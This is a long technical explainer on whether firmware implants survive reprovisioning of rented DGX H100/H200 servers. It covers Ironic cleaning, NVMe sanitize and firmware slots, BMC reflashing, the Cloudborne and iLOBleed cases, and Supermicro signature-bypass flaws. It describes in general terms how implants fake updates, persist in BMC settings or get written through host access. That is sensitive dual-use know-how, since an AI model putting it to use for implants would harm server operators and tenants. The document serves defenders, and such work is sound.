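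Cleaning a server with Ironic leaves the storage on its DPU unchanged unless the operator arranges otherwise. Ironic can register a DPU as a "child" of its server and switch its power on or off during cleaning. However, Ironic's own agent performs the default drive erasure, and steps on a child cannot rely on that agent running there.

Several of Ironic's hardware drivers can send optional firmware updates, mostly by having the BMC install an image, and the HPE drivers reset some settings by default. OpenStack's *Security Overview*, from release 2026.1, seems to contradict the cleaning manual by stating that the service ships with no code to check or modify firmware or firmware settings. Taken literally, that statement is too broad, but it fits the temporary operating system, which only erases drives unless the operator customizes it.

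OpenStack's statement about checking firmware is still accurate, because none of the listed steps compares the installed firmware with a trusted copy. The HPE update accepts a checksum for the image file, which can show that the operator supplied the intended file but not what the component held before or after the update. OpenStack encourages operators to write their own cleaning steps to ensure the integrity of each server's firmware.

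Cleaning leaves a server without an operating system. When the next user requests the server, Ironic installs one in a separate deployment stage. OpenStack's *Built-in hardware managers* lists `write_image` as the step that writes the new disk image. The whole cycle, which an operator might call "reprovisioning", may therefore erase and rewrite the drives without changing any other storage in the machine.

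### Code that a reinstall does replace

A reinstall replaces some low-level code, because certain chips receive their code from the drive at each start. A DGX H100/H200 has three main examples.

*Processor microcode* updates can come from a boot file, which a reinstall replaces. The UEFI normally loads its own copy of the microcode from flash before Linux starts, and a reinstall does not change that copy.

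GSP firmware comes with the GPU driver, so a reinstall normally replaces both. The DGX OS installer has an option to leave out the NVIDIA drivers. With that option, the GSP files should arrive only when someone installs a driver later.

The *boot loader* has two parts on most Linux systems. The first, the shim, carries a signature from Microsoft that most servers accept. It loads the second, usually GRUB, which loads the kernel. A reinstall replaces all these files. With Base Command Manager, the kernel and its start-up files come from the head node, so reinstalling one server does not replace the copies it will use at its next boot.

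Replacing these files removes an implant that depends on them, but an implant elsewhere could still alter the new files. For example, malicious code in the UEFI runs before the boot loader and could modify it in memory at every start, even though the copy on the drive is clean.

### The installer relies on existing firmware

The same problem affects the reinstall itself, because the server's old firmware has to start the installer. During a network reinstall, the sequence is roughly this:

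1. The UEFI starts from its existing flash chip.
2. The UEFI uses network-boot code of its own or from the network card's option ROM.
3. That code and the card's firmware fetch a boot program from another server.
4. The UEFI checks the program's signature, if Secure Boot is on, and runs it.
5. The boot program fetches a kernel and a temporary operating system, which then erases or rewrites the drives.

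New code does not run until the fourth step. An implant in the UEFI or the option ROM would run earlier and could interfere with everything that follows, for instance by altering the installer in memory or putting a malicious file back on the drive after the installer finished.

Secure Boot helps with only part of this, and network installations often don't use it. According to OpenStack, Linux distributors tend not to obtain the necessary signatures for network-boot programs. Most of Ironic's example configurations use iPXE, which an operator would have to sign with a private key that the servers have been set up to trust. The operator could instead boot from the network with the signed shim and GRUB, which have fewer features. Turning Secure Boot off removes the UEFI's check on the program that starts the installer. Because the UEFI performs this check, a compromised UEFI could skip it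 even when Secure Boot is on.

An operator can load the DGX OS installer without using the network card. If the operator uses a virtual disc, the BMC delivers the installer, and a compromised BMC could change it. The operator's checksum comparison does not detect this, because it happens before the BMC receives the file. A USB drive avoids both the virtual disc and the network, so it is the better choice when the operator suspects the BMC, though it still relies on the UEFI. Better still, the operator can rewrite the BMC and UEFI before reinstalling the operating system, so that clean firmware starts the installer.

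### The Cloudborne test

The clearest public demonstration of firmware surviving a reprovisioning cycle comes from Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2018), which the firmware-security company released in February 2019. Eclypsium tested SoftLayer, IBM's bare-metal cloud service, and called the weakness it found Cloudborne. It chose a data center with a small supply of one type of server, which improved its chance of renting the same machine twice. The test had five steps:

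1. Eclypsium rented a server, recorded its serial numbers and confirmed that the BMC had the latest firmware available from its maker, Supermicro.
2. It changed a single bit in a copy of the BMC firmware and wrote the altered copy to the BMC. The bit was in a comment in a text file, so the change was harmless.
3. It added a BMC user account with administrator rights.
4. It returned the server to IBM, which put the machine through its normal process for reclaiming servers.
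5. It made more rental requests until it received the same server, which it identified by the chassis serial number.

IBM's process had deleted the extra user account, so it had evidently reached the BMC, but it had not rewritten the altered firmware. The BMC's logs had also survived, and its root password, which gives full control, was unchanged. A provider could truthfully say that it "resets the BMC" between customers and still leave an implant in place.

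The version number would not have revealed the change, because Eclypsium had started with the latest release and altering a comment would not normally affect the version that the BMC reports. A routine update that skips firmware that is already current would probably not have replaced the altered firmware.

Eclypsium tested one server in one provider's cloud, and did not test the firmware of its UEFI, drives or network cards. The result shows that IBM's process missed the BMC on that machine, but not how many servers had the same problem. The same change should fail on a DGX H100/H200, where the BMC's ERoT should reject the altered image. This check would not clear old logs or change a password.

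### IBM's response

Eclypsium first reported the problem to IBM in September 2018. IBM published an advisory on February 25, 2019, the day before Eclypsium released its findings. Barth's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component* quotes IBM's new policy of reflashing every BMC, including those "already reporting up-to-date firmware", with factory firmware before giving the server to another customer. IBM would also erase the BMC's logs and generate new passwords, according to The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware*, so the policy addressed everything that had survived the test.

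The two companies disagreed about how severe the weakness was. IBM rated it low, because BMCs have little processing power and each customer's BMCs were on a separate private network. IBM also said it had found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness. Eclypsium rated it 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on a standard scale. Eclypsium has the better argument about what an implant could do, because a BMC needs little processing power to cause harm when it can read the server's memory, control its keyboard and screen, and reinstall its operating system.

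Malicious BMC firmware could survive a reflash by interfering with its own replacement. Sheridan (2019), in *'Cloudborne'*, interviewed HD Moore, a security researcher whose team at Rapid7 had obtained similar results some years earlier without publicizing them. Moore called IBM's reflash policy a good start but an incomplete solution, because the BMC's existing firmware handles the update. To rule out interference, the provider needs a way to write the flash, or to check it afterward, that does not depend on the BMC's existing code.

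### What a provider's policy needs to cover

IBM's 2019 statement covers only the BMC, although Eclypsium had recommended that providers also reflash the UEFI and check the firmware of other devices. The statement also doesn't show what other companies do. The Register suspected that the largest providers already reflashed their servers. John Loucaides, Eclypsium's vice president of engineering, told Sheridan that most people ignore firmware altogether, but neither he nor The Register gave figures.

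OpenStack's 2026.1 documentation indicates that a provider running Ironic with its default settings does not reflash a DGX between customers. A provider may have added its own steps, but a customer cannot tell from the software's name or from a freshly installed operating system.

A customer who needs assurance should therefore ask the provider for a written policy and read its wording closely. "We securely wipe every server" may refer only to the drives, and "We update firmware between customers" may describe a routine update that skips components whose version numbers are already current. IBM's wording was more useful because it included components that were already up to date. For a DGX H100/H200, an adequate policy would name the BMC, UEFI, GPU tray, network cards and drives, and state whether the provider also replaces the backup images.

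Eclypsium advises customers to consider reflashing newly rented servers themselves, which is practical only if the provider gives them access to the update tools and the BMC. Many of the same precautions apply. A customer who reflashes a BMC through its existing firmware faces the problem Moore described.

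## What erasing or replacing the drives rewrites

Erasing a drive removes user data but leaves the drive's firmware in place. This is true even of the most thorough erase command in NVMe, the standard for how a server communicates with its solid-state drives. Changing the firmware takes a separate update, and only replacing the drive removes everything in it at once. A DGX H100/H200 has ten NVMe drives, each with its own firmware.

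### How a drive keeps firmware apart from data

An NVMe drive consists of flash chips and a controller, a small computer that runs the drive's firmware. The server accesses the flash only through the controller, which maps each block number to a location in the flash. The firmware has no block numbers, so an installer can write to every block without changing the firmware.

The firmware and the user data may still share the same chips. NVM Express (2024), the industry group that publishes the standard, warns in revision 2.0e of its base specification that a laboratory that removes the chips from a drive may no longer be able to tell which ones contain firmware. The separation between firmware and user data therefore depends on the controller, whose code an implant would replace. In February 2015 the security company Kaspersky reported that a hacking group had reprogrammed the firmware of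 hard drives from several makers, so that its code survived reformatting and the installation of a new operating system.

### How far each erase method reaches

Drives contain more flash than they make available. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a draft written for NIST, gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of flash and 900 GB of usable capacity. The controller uses the rest to spread wear and replace worn-out blocks, so old copies of data can remain there. The erase methods differ mainly in whether they reach these spare areas.

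| Method | Data in numbered blocks | Old data in spare areas | Firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting with ordinary writes | Replaced | May remain | Unchanged |
| Format NVM without secure erase | No longer readable through the drive | May remain | Unchanged (inferred) |
| Format NVM with secure erase | Erased in the chosen part of the drive | Erased for the same part | Unchanged (inferred) |
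| Sanitize | Erased | Erased | Unchanged (inferred) |

The Format NVM command prepares a drive's storage for new use. An NVMe drive can contain several namespaces, which the operating system treats as separate disks. The command formats one namespace or all of them, depending on the drive's design and how the operator issues the command. The operator can also request a secure erase, which erases the user data or deletes the key that encrypts it. Without that request, the drive must stop returning the old data but need not destroy it.

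Sanitize is stricter. A drive that supports the command must offer at least one of three methods:

- *Block erase* clears the flash with a low-level operation specific to that kind of memory.
- *Crypto erase* changes the encryption keys, so that the old data remains on the chips but nobody can decrypt it.
- *Overwrite* writes a fixed pattern everywhere that user data could be, one or more times. Repeated passes wear out flash.

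Crypto erase typically takes a fraction of a second, according to Chandramouli and Hibbard, but they advise against relying on it if anyone stored sensitive data on the drive before turning encryption on. They also note that self-encrypting drives may leave some areas unencrypted, such as one for programs that run before the operating system. Changing the key doesn't erase unencrypted areas, and this one can hold code, so an operator should ask the drive's maker how to clear it.

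A sanitize command returns as soon as the operation starts, and the drive continues the work in the background. A script that checks only whether the command succeeded could therefore record the erase as finished too early. The drive reports the result in its sanitize status log. The operator cannot cancel the operation, and it resumes after a reset or a power cut.

On newer drives, "sanitized" may not mean that the whole drive was sanitized. StorageNewsletter's *FMS 2025* (2025) reported the release of NVMe 2.3, and heise online's *New NVMe specifications for AI, cloud, enterprise and client applications* explains that this version can sanitize part of a drive, while earlier versions could sanitize only the whole drive. The DGX H100/H200 came out before NVMe 2.3, so its original drives are unlikely to support partial sanitization. For newer machines, an erase record should state whether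 the operation covered the whole drive.

### What sanitize leaves in place

Under the NVM Express specification, a sanitize operation covers every location on the drive that can hold user data, including caches, spare flash and any memory the server can use directly. Geldman and Hatfield, of the drive makers Kioxia and Seagate, describe the target as everything that is, was or could be user data. The specification excludes boot partitions, the replay-protected memory block and any other memory that does not contain user data.

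Of the areas that erasing excludes, boot partitions matter most for persistence, because they can hold code that the server runs at start-up. AnandTech's *NVMe 1.3 Specification Published With New Features For Client And Enterprise SSDs* explains that they let a computer keep its UEFI on the drive instead of in a separate SPI flash chip. They come in pairs, so that an update can write and check one copy before the computer switches to it. They are designed for small devices such as phones, and AnandTech thought drive makers were unlikely ever to put them in drives that users can replace. The DGX's drives therefore probably have none. An operator can check by reading the register in each NVMe controller that shows whether it supports boot partitions.

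The replay-protected memory block is a small area of the drive that accepts writes only from software that holds a secret key. It also rejects copies of earlier valid writes. One use is protecting boot partitions from tampering. The block stores data rather than controller code, so an implant is less likely there, but its contents pass from one user to the next.

The scope rule does not mention the drive's firmware slots, each of which holds one complete firmware image. They contain no user data, so the exclusion should cover them. The specification's section on firmware updates supports this reading, because it describes a separate pair of commands for changing a slot and does not mention sanitize. The reading also makes practical sense, because an interrupted sanitize operation has to resume when power returns, and the controller needs its firmware to do that.

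An implant could also hide stolen data or extra code in the spare flash. Sanitize should remove that material, but the controller carries out the operation, and malicious firmware could skip it and report success. NVM Express acknowledges that the result is very hard to prove even on an uncompromised drive, because an auditor can read only the numbered blocks. Some drives return errors when an auditor tries to read erased blocks. Others avoid the errors by rewriting the blocks, which destroys the evidence of the original erase. A press release from NVM Express (2024) lists storage verification after sanitizing as a new feature. That may help an auditor check the data areas, but it does not check the firmware.

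### What NIST's guidelines cover

NIST (2025) released the final version of its sanitization guidelines, SP 800-88 Revision 2, on September 26, 2025. Companies often cite this series when they promise to wipe a drive. Its aim is confidentiality, which here means preventing the next holder of a drive from recovering the previous holder's data. It sorts methods by how hard that recovery would be:

- Clear protects against someone who uses the drive's normal interface.
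- Purge protects against advanced laboratory techniques and leaves the drive potentially reusable.
- Destroy gives similar protection and leaves the drive unusable.

None of these definitions requires the drive's firmware to be genuine. The July 2025 draft does not discuss malicious firmware, and NIST does not list it among the important revisions in the final version, so the final text probably does not address the problem. The guidelines leave most technical detail to other standards, mainly IEEE 2883.

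A drive can thus meet the purge standard and still contain an implant. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft describes a related misconception, that a sanitized drive is in the same state as a new one, when often it is not. The draft's list of details for a sanitization certificate includes the drive's serial number, the erase method and the version of the erasing tool, but not the drive's firmware version. The certificate would help with firmware checks if the operator added the version in each firmware slot and the date the firmware was last rewritten.

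The draft also recommends asking drive makers which areas each sanitize command does not reach. Their answers would help find firmware stores as well as leftover data.

### Rewriting a drive's firmware

The NVMe standard defines the update in four steps:

1. The host sends the new image to the controller, in one or more pieces, with the Firmware Image Download command. This does not change any slot.
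2. The host sends a Firmware Commit command that specifies a slot and an action. The controller checks the image and writes it to that slot.
3. The host resets the controller, which then starts from the new image. Some drives can switch to the new image without a reset.
4. After a reset, the host sets up its connection to the drive again.

The check in the second step may be weak. The NVMe standard requires the controller to reject an image with missing or overlapping pieces, but it leaves digital signatures to the manufacturer, so NVMe support doesn't show that a drive rejects altered firmware. *Datacenter NVMe SSD Specification* (Stenfort, Prewitt and colleagues, 2023) covers secure boot separately from firmware updates and data erasure. A buyer can ask whether a particular model meets its secure boot requirements.

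A drive can have up to seven firmware slots, and each commit writes only one. If an operator writes a clean image to slot 2, an implant in slot 3 remains there and could run again. A later Firmware Commit command can activate an image already in a slot without a new download. If the new image fails to load, the controller can also revert automatically to the most recently activated slot or to a read-only image, if the drive has one.

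A full rewrite should therefore repeat the download and commit for every writable slot. On Linux, `nvme fw-log` lists the firmware version in each slot, which helps the operator find any slot they missed. The drive reports these versions itself, so they cannot prove that the contents are clean.

Some manufacturers make slot 1 read-only, so standard update commands cannot write an implant to it. This makes the slot a useful fallback, but the operator cannot update it either, and an old version with a known flaw would remain there for the life of the drive.

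Activation can also fail. Some firmware images need a more extensive reset than others, and after the commit the drive reports which kind is needed. If the host performs a lesser reset, the drive keeps running its old firmware. A full power cycle of the server avoids this problem. The drive may also block activation of an older version, so downgrading may not be possible.

The normal firmware update process does not change boot partitions. The Firmware Commit command has a separate action for replacing one.

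All these commands go through the firmware already running, so they share the weakness Moore pointed out in BMC reflashes. NVIDIA lists no ERoT for the drives in a DGX H100/H200, so no separate chip is known to check them. Rewriting the firmware before sanitizing still makes sense, because clean firmware should then carry out the erase.

### Drive updates on the DGX H100/H200

NVIDIA lists six supported drive models for these updates, and the procedure depends on the drive and the BMC version. The procedure changed with BMC release 26.11.10 in November 2026.

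| Drive | BMC 26.11.10 or later | Earlier BMC releases |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung PM1743 | Out-of-band, from the motherboard tray package | Staged, from the component package |
| Kioxia CM7 | Out-of-band, from the motherboard tray package | Staged, from the component package |
| Micron 7450 Pro | Out-of-band, if the drive runs firmware E2MU300 or later | Staged, from the component package |
| Samsung PM9A3 | Staged, from the component package | Staged, from the component package |
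| Samsung PM1733 EVT2 | Staged, from the component package | Staged, from the component package |
| Kioxia CM6 | Staged, from the component package | Staged, from the component package |

In a staged update, the operator starts the operating system, uploads the component package to the BMC and waits for the task to reach 100%. The operator then reboots the server and checks the BMC's event log and the drives' firmware versions. Reaching 100% probably means only that the package is ready, and the UEFI probably writes the firmware during the reboot. That would explain why NVIDIA requires at least UEFI version 1.7.8 as well as BMC version 25.12.11.

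Because of the November change, an existing reprovisioning script that still sends the component package will no longer update the PM1743, CM7 or 7450 Pro once the BMC has been updated. A server with mixed drives may need both packages. The new method also works only if the motherboard tray package contains firmware for that drive, and NVIDIA does not mention drives in its summary of the one-shot motherboard update. A successful tray update may not have included every drive, so an operator should check each drive's firmware version afterward.

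NVIDIA's drive instructions do not specify which slots these updates write, or whether they rewrite a drive that already reports the current version. For a forced rewrite, the in-band `nvme-cli` tool gives the operator more control because it sends the download and commit commands directly and lets the operator choose the slot. NVIDIA recommends it for Micron drives with older firmware. Because the update is in-band, it is best to run the tool from a clean, freshly booted system that does not load from the suspect drives.

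### Replacing a drive

Replacing a drive removes its data, firmware slots, boot partitions and replay-protected memory together. It is the only one of these procedures that does not require trusting the old controller, so it is the best choice when an operator has a specific reason to suspect a drive. Replacing all ten drives between ordinary users would be expensive, so rewriting the firmware and then running a sanitize operation is a more practical routine.

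A replacement drive comes with its own firmware. A spare from another server or a refurbished unit may have had many previous users, so it needs the same firmware rewrite as the drives already in the machine.

The old data can also return from another drive. The two M.2 drives in a DGX H100/H200 normally mirror each other, so after an operator replaces one, the system copies the other's contents to the new drive, including any malicious files. Replacing or erasing both drives before reinstalling the operating system prevents this.

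An implant outside the drives, for example in the UEFI's flash chip, survives even if the operator replaces all ten drives. The removed drives still contain their data. Chandramouli and Hibbard treat a drive as outside the organization's control if someone returns it under warranty and does not get it back, so the operator should sanitize or destroy it before it leaves.

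## Rewriting the BMC

A normal firmware update replaces the BMC's code but usually keeps its settings, while a factory reset restores the default settings without replacing the code. An implant could be in the code or the settings, so an operator who wants a clean BMC has to update the firmware, do a factory reset and replace the backup image. These steps may still fail on a compromised BMC, because the BMC carries out most of the work itself.

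### What the BMC's flash contains

A BMC usually runs Linux, so its flash resembles a small system drive. The firmware-security company Binarly has published the flash layout for one Supermicro motherboard, the X12STW-F. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) gives the sizes of the main regions, and *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) also lists areas for settings.

| Region | What it holds | Size | Does the vendor's signature cover it? |
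|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | The first code the BMC loads from flash | 0.7 MB | Yes |
| Kernel | The core of the BMC's Linux system | 3.3 MB | Yes |
| Root file system | Programs, including the code that checks updates | 41.3 MB | Yes |
| Region map and signature table | The position and size of each region | Under 0.1 MB | Yes |
| Boot-loader environment | Settings for the boot loader | Not given | No |
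| Settings storage (labeled "nvram") | Probably accounts, network settings and logs | Not given | No |

The vendor can't sign the settings in advance, because they differ between servers and change with use. A signature check on the firmware therefore doesn't verify the contents of the writable areas.

The flash often also holds a backup image. On the DGX B300, NVIDIA calls the two copies flash partitions, and the BMC's web dashboard shows the version in each. Some BMCs also have a separate EEPROM. The one in HPE's iLO 4 holds the server's serial number and factory password, according to HD Moore's August 2026 talk at the Black Hat security conference (Moore, in *Lights Out*). Rewriting the flash doesn't change that EEPROM.

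### Reset, factory reset, update and full write

The table shows what each operation does on an uncompromised BMC. Products differ, and several entries are inferences from how BMCs usually work.

| Part of the BMC | Cold reset | Factory reset | Normal update that keeps settings | Full write of the flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active firmware image | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rewritten | Rewritten |
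| Backup image | Unchanged | Unchanged | Often unchanged until a background copy | Rewritten, if it is on the same chip |
| Accounts and network settings | Unchanged | Back to defaults | Unchanged | Replaced |
| Logs | Unchanged | Depends on the product | Unchanged | Erased |
| Other files in the writable area | Unchanged | May remain | May remain | Erased |

**A cold reset** restarts the BMC. On the DGX B300, the operator sends `mc reset cold` with ipmitool, a standard tool for controlling BMCs, and the BMC is running its new firmware a couple of minutes later. A restart removes malicious code only if none of it is in the flash.

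**A factory reset** restores default settings. The DGX B300 procedure includes one, using a command that cuts and restores the server's mains power with a "Restore to Defaults" option. According to NVIDIA, it resets the BMC's configuration and returns the login to "admin" with the password "admin". The operator then has to set a new password and, on networks without automatic addressing, the BMC's address. Until the password changes, anyone who can reach the BMC and knows the default login can get in, so it is safest to do the reset on an isolated network.

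The power cycle also activates firmware that the operator has already installed, so it looks like a deeper cleaning than it is. The restore option itself installs no firmware. NVIDIA mentions the configuration and credentials, but not logs, certificates or other stored files, so an operator should check those separately. On the GB200, NVIDIA has separate commands for a controller's writable file system and its eMMC, so one reset may not reach every writable area.

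**A normal update** writes new code to the active image. In the DGX B300 procedure, the BMC seems to keep its settings, because the operator uses the same address and login after the update and resets them only later. An account that an earlier user added would probably survive too. In the Cloudborne test, by contrast, IBM's process deleted an extra account but left the altered firmware in place.

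**A full write** replaces every byte on the chip, including the settings. Vendors' ordinary update tools rarely do this, partly because the same chip may hold serial numbers, network addresses and licenses that the server needs.

### Why a BMC can fake its own update

In a normal out-of-band update, the BMC receives the new image, checks it and writes it to its own flash. Ivanov describes three stages in the check on Supermicro boards:

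1. The BMC reads a public key from its current firmware and a signature from the new image.
2. It reads a table in the new image that lists the regions the signature covers, and calculates a hash of those regions.
3. It uses the key to compare the signature with the hash, and allows the update if they match.

All three stages rely on software already in the BMC. On the X12STW-F, the checking code is in a library in the BMC's operating system, where an implant might be. Malicious code there could reject a clean image, accept an altered one, or write nothing and report success. It could also let the update go ahead and add itself to the new image.

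The version number can't confirm afterward that the BMC was rewritten, because the BMC itself reports that number. Encrypting the connection or verifying the download doesn't help either, because the problem starts after the image reaches the BMC.

Researchers demonstrated this kind of persistence before anyone reported it in an attack. The 2018 Black Hat paper *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC* described hiding code in a BMC's operating system so that it survived firmware updates. *Subverting your server through its BMC* (Gazet, Perigaud and Czarny, 2018) examined how an attacker could use the update mechanism of HPE's iLO 4 to remain in a server long-term.

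### iLOBleed, a documented case

The Iranian security company Amnpardaz found an implant that did this in real attacks. Its original report, dated December 28, 2021, named the malware Implant.ARM.iLOBleed. The implant was in the firmware of iLO 4, the BMC in HPE's Gen8 and Gen9 servers. Amnpardaz had been investigating related incidents since 2020.

The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* quotes the report's description of the attack. The attackers disguised the implant as a module of the iLO firmware and used it to wipe the server's disks at intervals, so an administrator could reinstall the operating system and later lose everything again.

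The implant also blocked firmware updates and displayed a false version number. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces a screenshot in which an infected iLO shows version 2.55 on the login page of version 2.30. HPE had redesigned the page between the two versions, so the old design showed that the number was false. An administrator who checked only the number would have concluded that the update had worked, and an implant that also imitated the new page would have left no such clue.

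HPE and Amnpardaz gave different advice. HPE's January 2022 advisory, in a copy on BugZero (2022), linked iLOBleed to a flaw that HPE had patched in 2017 and told customers to install the patched firmware. It said that iLO 5 was not affected. In an HPE forum thread, *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a member of Amnpardaz's staff warned that the latest patches were not enough:

- If the implant was already present, it would simulate the update.
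- If the server was clean, an attacker could install an older, vulnerable version, add the implant and then raise the version again.

The Amnpardaz employee also wrote that the company had seen attacks affect some newer Gen10 servers, which have iLO 5, although it had found the persistent implant only in iLO 4. iLO 5 could block downgrades, but an administrator had to turn that protection on.

HPE's advice makes sense for a clean server, because the patch fixes a known vulnerability. For a server that may already be infected, Amnpardaz's warning matters more, because the implant faked firmware updates. Amnpardaz later released a scanner for iLO firmware.

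The scale of the attacks is unclear from the public evidence. SecurityWeek noted that Amnpardaz had shared no details about the victims except that they were organizations in Iran, and The Record reported that nobody knew how the attackers had first installed the implant. HPE did not dispute that the implant existed.

### Writing the flash without the BMC's help

The most dependable way to replace suspect BMC firmware is to write the flash chip with an external programmer, because none of the BMC's code runs during the process. A technician disconnects the server's power, attaches the programmer to the chip, saves a copy of the old contents for examination, writes a clean image and reads it back. This requires physical access, skilled labor and an image in the right format, so it suits a machine under suspicion better than a routine change of user. Vendors' update packages are not always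 raw chip images, so the operator may have to ask the vendor for one. If the vendor won't supply it, the operator can replace the board that carries the BMC.

On some older servers, software on the host can also write the BMC's flash directly. The AST2400 and AST2500, two widely used BMC chips, contain internal connections that give the host access to the BMC's memory and flash controller. Moore notes that these connections are enabled by default, although firmware can disable them. Researchers disclosed the weakness in 2019 under the name Pantsdown.

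Host-based flashing bypasses the BMC's update software, so malware on the host could also use it to write the flash. Chamorro and Weekly call it an abuse of an open interface for this reason, though they acknowledge that people may think of it as a normal way to recover a corrupted BMC. If a provider gives customers full control of the host, the risk of leaving this route open outweighs its usefulness for repair, because a customer could install an implant without ever logging in to the BMC.

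Many BMCs also have an official in-band management channel. Moore found that on servers with OpenBMC, an open-source BMC system, this channel gives the host's administrator full rights over the BMC without a BMC password, unless the operator restricts it. The administrator can then add accounts and change passwords. Bare-metal providers commonly disable the channel for this reason. If a provider left it open while a customer was using the server, the BMC's settings are as suspect as its code.

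### The Supermicro update flaws

Signature checks are supposed to stop anyone from installing altered firmware through the normal update process. On a series of Supermicro servers, they failed three times between January 2025 and January 2026. The flaws were in how the BMC determined which parts of an image the signature covered. An attacker could alter code that the BMC would run and still pass the check.

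| Flaw | Disclosed | What was wrong | Version with the fix, on the board Binarly tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | The check could accept an altered image | X12STW-F: 01.06.17 |
| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | The first fix was incomplete | X12STW-F: 01.07.09 |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | A different version of the check had a similar flaw | X13SEM-F: 01.05.02 |
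| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | The fix for CVE-2025-7937 was incomplete | X12STW-F: 01.08.08 |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | The fix for CVE-2025-6198 was incomplete | X13SEM-F: 01.06.10 |

NVIDIA's offensive security team found the first flaw, and Binarly found the other four. Supermicro confirmed Binarly's findings and issued fixes. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, Binarly notified Supermicro of CVE-2025-12007 on October 16, 2025, and Supermicro published its own disclosure on January 17, 2026.

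Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* from January 2025 lists selected boards in families from X11 to X14 and H12 to H14, among others, as affected. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure* on the two September flaws lists 33 boards for CVE-2025-7937 and 98 boards and chassis-management modules for CVE-2025-6198. Both lists include the X12DPG-OA6, which Supermicro has used in GPU servers. The flaws are in Supermicro's own checking code, so they do not directly affect the DGX H100/H200.

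#### What the flaws mean for persistence

Supermicro rated each of the five flaws 7.2 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs administrator access to the BMC first. That requirement makes the flaws less useful for breaking in, but it does not reduce the danger on a server that many people use in turn. With a stolen password or a badly restricted account, one user could install altered firmware during a short period of access, and changing the password afterward would not remove it.

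An attacker could also trick an administrator into installing the altered image. The BMC's signature check would not have caught it, so Ivanov advises downloading firmware from the vendor's website and comparing the file's hash with the published value before every update.

Because the fixes were incomplete, a server could have every available patch and still accept altered firmware. An operator who updated an X12STW-F to version 01.07.09 fixed CVE-2025-7937 but remained exposed to CVE-2025-12006. A record that a server was patched in 2025 therefore doesn't show that its update check worked. If someone untrusted had administrator access to an affected BMC before the January 2026 fixes, it is safest to assume that a normal update may not have cleaned it.

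Ivanov reviewed the January 2026 versions and concluded that they fix the problem on both test boards. Two weaknesses remain:

- Supermicro kept the same signing key. Older, vulnerable images still have valid signatures, and the new versions reject them only because their regions are in different positions.
- On the X13SEM-F, the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system. The earlier check ran in a more protected environment. An attacker who already controls that operating system could potentially bypass the new checks.

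The fix should keep altered firmware out of a clean BMC, but because of the second weakness, it can't guarantee that an infected BMC will install a clean image.

#### Whether anyone has exploited them

Supermicro said in its September 2025 bulletin that it knew of no malicious use. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation of CVE-2025-12006 as "none" on January 17, 2026, in an assessment included in MITRE's official record for the vulnerability, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*.

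GCVE, a public vulnerability database, disagrees with the other sources and marks the original flaw, CVE-2024-10237, as exploited. It cites an entry from September 25, 2025, the day after Binarly published its findings and working examples. According to that entry, CISA had not added the flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. The listing is a reason for caution but weak evidence of an actual attack. Firmware implants are also hard to detect, so the lack of confirmed cases does little to show that any particular server is clean.

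### How much a root of trust checks

A root of trust, such as the ERoT in a DGX, relies on code or hardware that the BMC's software cannot change, so an implant that gets past the BMC's update check should still fail to run at the next restart.

CVE-2025-6198 showed that this protection depends on how much of the firmware the root of trust checks. Supermicro's documentation for the X13SEM-F describes a root-of-trust feature, yet Binarly installed an image with an altered kernel and the BMC ran it. Ivanov found that at start-up the board verified only the boot loader, whose region takes up about 1 MB of the roughly 45 MB that the update signature covers. The board checked the kernel and the root file system only during the update, and that check was flawed.

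Binarly had also found that the X13SEM-F used test keys to verify some parts of the image at start-up. Supermicro replied that other code authenticated the image with its production keys. Ivanov argues that CVE-2025-6198 undermines this reply, since the production-key check was the one that failed. The argument is sound, because two checks protect a server better than one only if each would stop an altered image on its own.

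A feature list is not enough to answer these questions. Supermicro's *Security Center* lists "Silicon Root of Trust", "Automatic Firmware Recovery" and "Anti-rollback" for its X12, H12, X13 and H13 products, with a note that some features may not apply to all of them. Yet in 2025 Binarly installed older BMC firmware on an X13 board, the X13SEM-F.

On a DGX H100/H200, the BMC's ERoT offers stronger protection than a check inside the BMC's operating system. NVIDIA would need to confirm whether the ERoT verifies the kernel and file system at each start, as well as the boot loader. If it does, and it works as intended, it would prevent the kind of change that Binarly made, but it still wouldn't check the writable settings.

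### The August 2026 findings

Moore's 2026 research showed that those settings can be enough for an implant. CVE-2026-65221 is a flaw in the feature that restores a BMC's configuration from a saved file. The file is unsigned, and the BMC ignores the result of its only checksum. An attacker could use the feature to leave a file that the BMC runs with full rights each time it starts.

Moore rated the risk as medium and confirmed the flaw on about four generations of hardware. The flaw matters more for cleaning a server than that rating suggests, because the attack never changes the signed firmware. A signature check would therefore not detect it, and Moore reports that a reset does not clear it. An update that keeps the settings would probably keep the malicious file too. A full write of the flash should remove the file, if the writable area is on that chip.

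Restoring a configuration backup could also put a malicious file back on a clean BMC. Operators often save a BMC's settings before an update and restore them afterward. A backup made before any untrusted user had access to the server is safer, and entering the few necessary settings by hand is safer still.

Moore also found that Huawei's openUBMC 26.06 shipped with a shared key for SNMPv3, a network-monitoring protocol, and that the key gave full administrator rights. Resetting the administrator's password left the key in place. A reprovisioning script that changes only passwords could miss other credentials of this kind.

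Both findings come from Moore's survey of 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. Moore tested some of the results on nine physical servers. The survey produced 123 confirmed findings, 9 of them critical and 14 high-risk, and 35 draft advisories for eight vendors. Most of the flaws require a valid login, but four chains of flaws in three vendors' software give an attacker administrator access without one.

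Moore also found weak update checks at several vendors not named in the talk. One vendor's images appeared to have only a checksum, which catches accidental damage but not deliberate changes. Another vendor's BMC read its verification key from a file that an attacker could replace. Still, Moore said that altering the firmware is difficult even with full control of a running BMC, so a compromised BMC does not always have a firmware implant.

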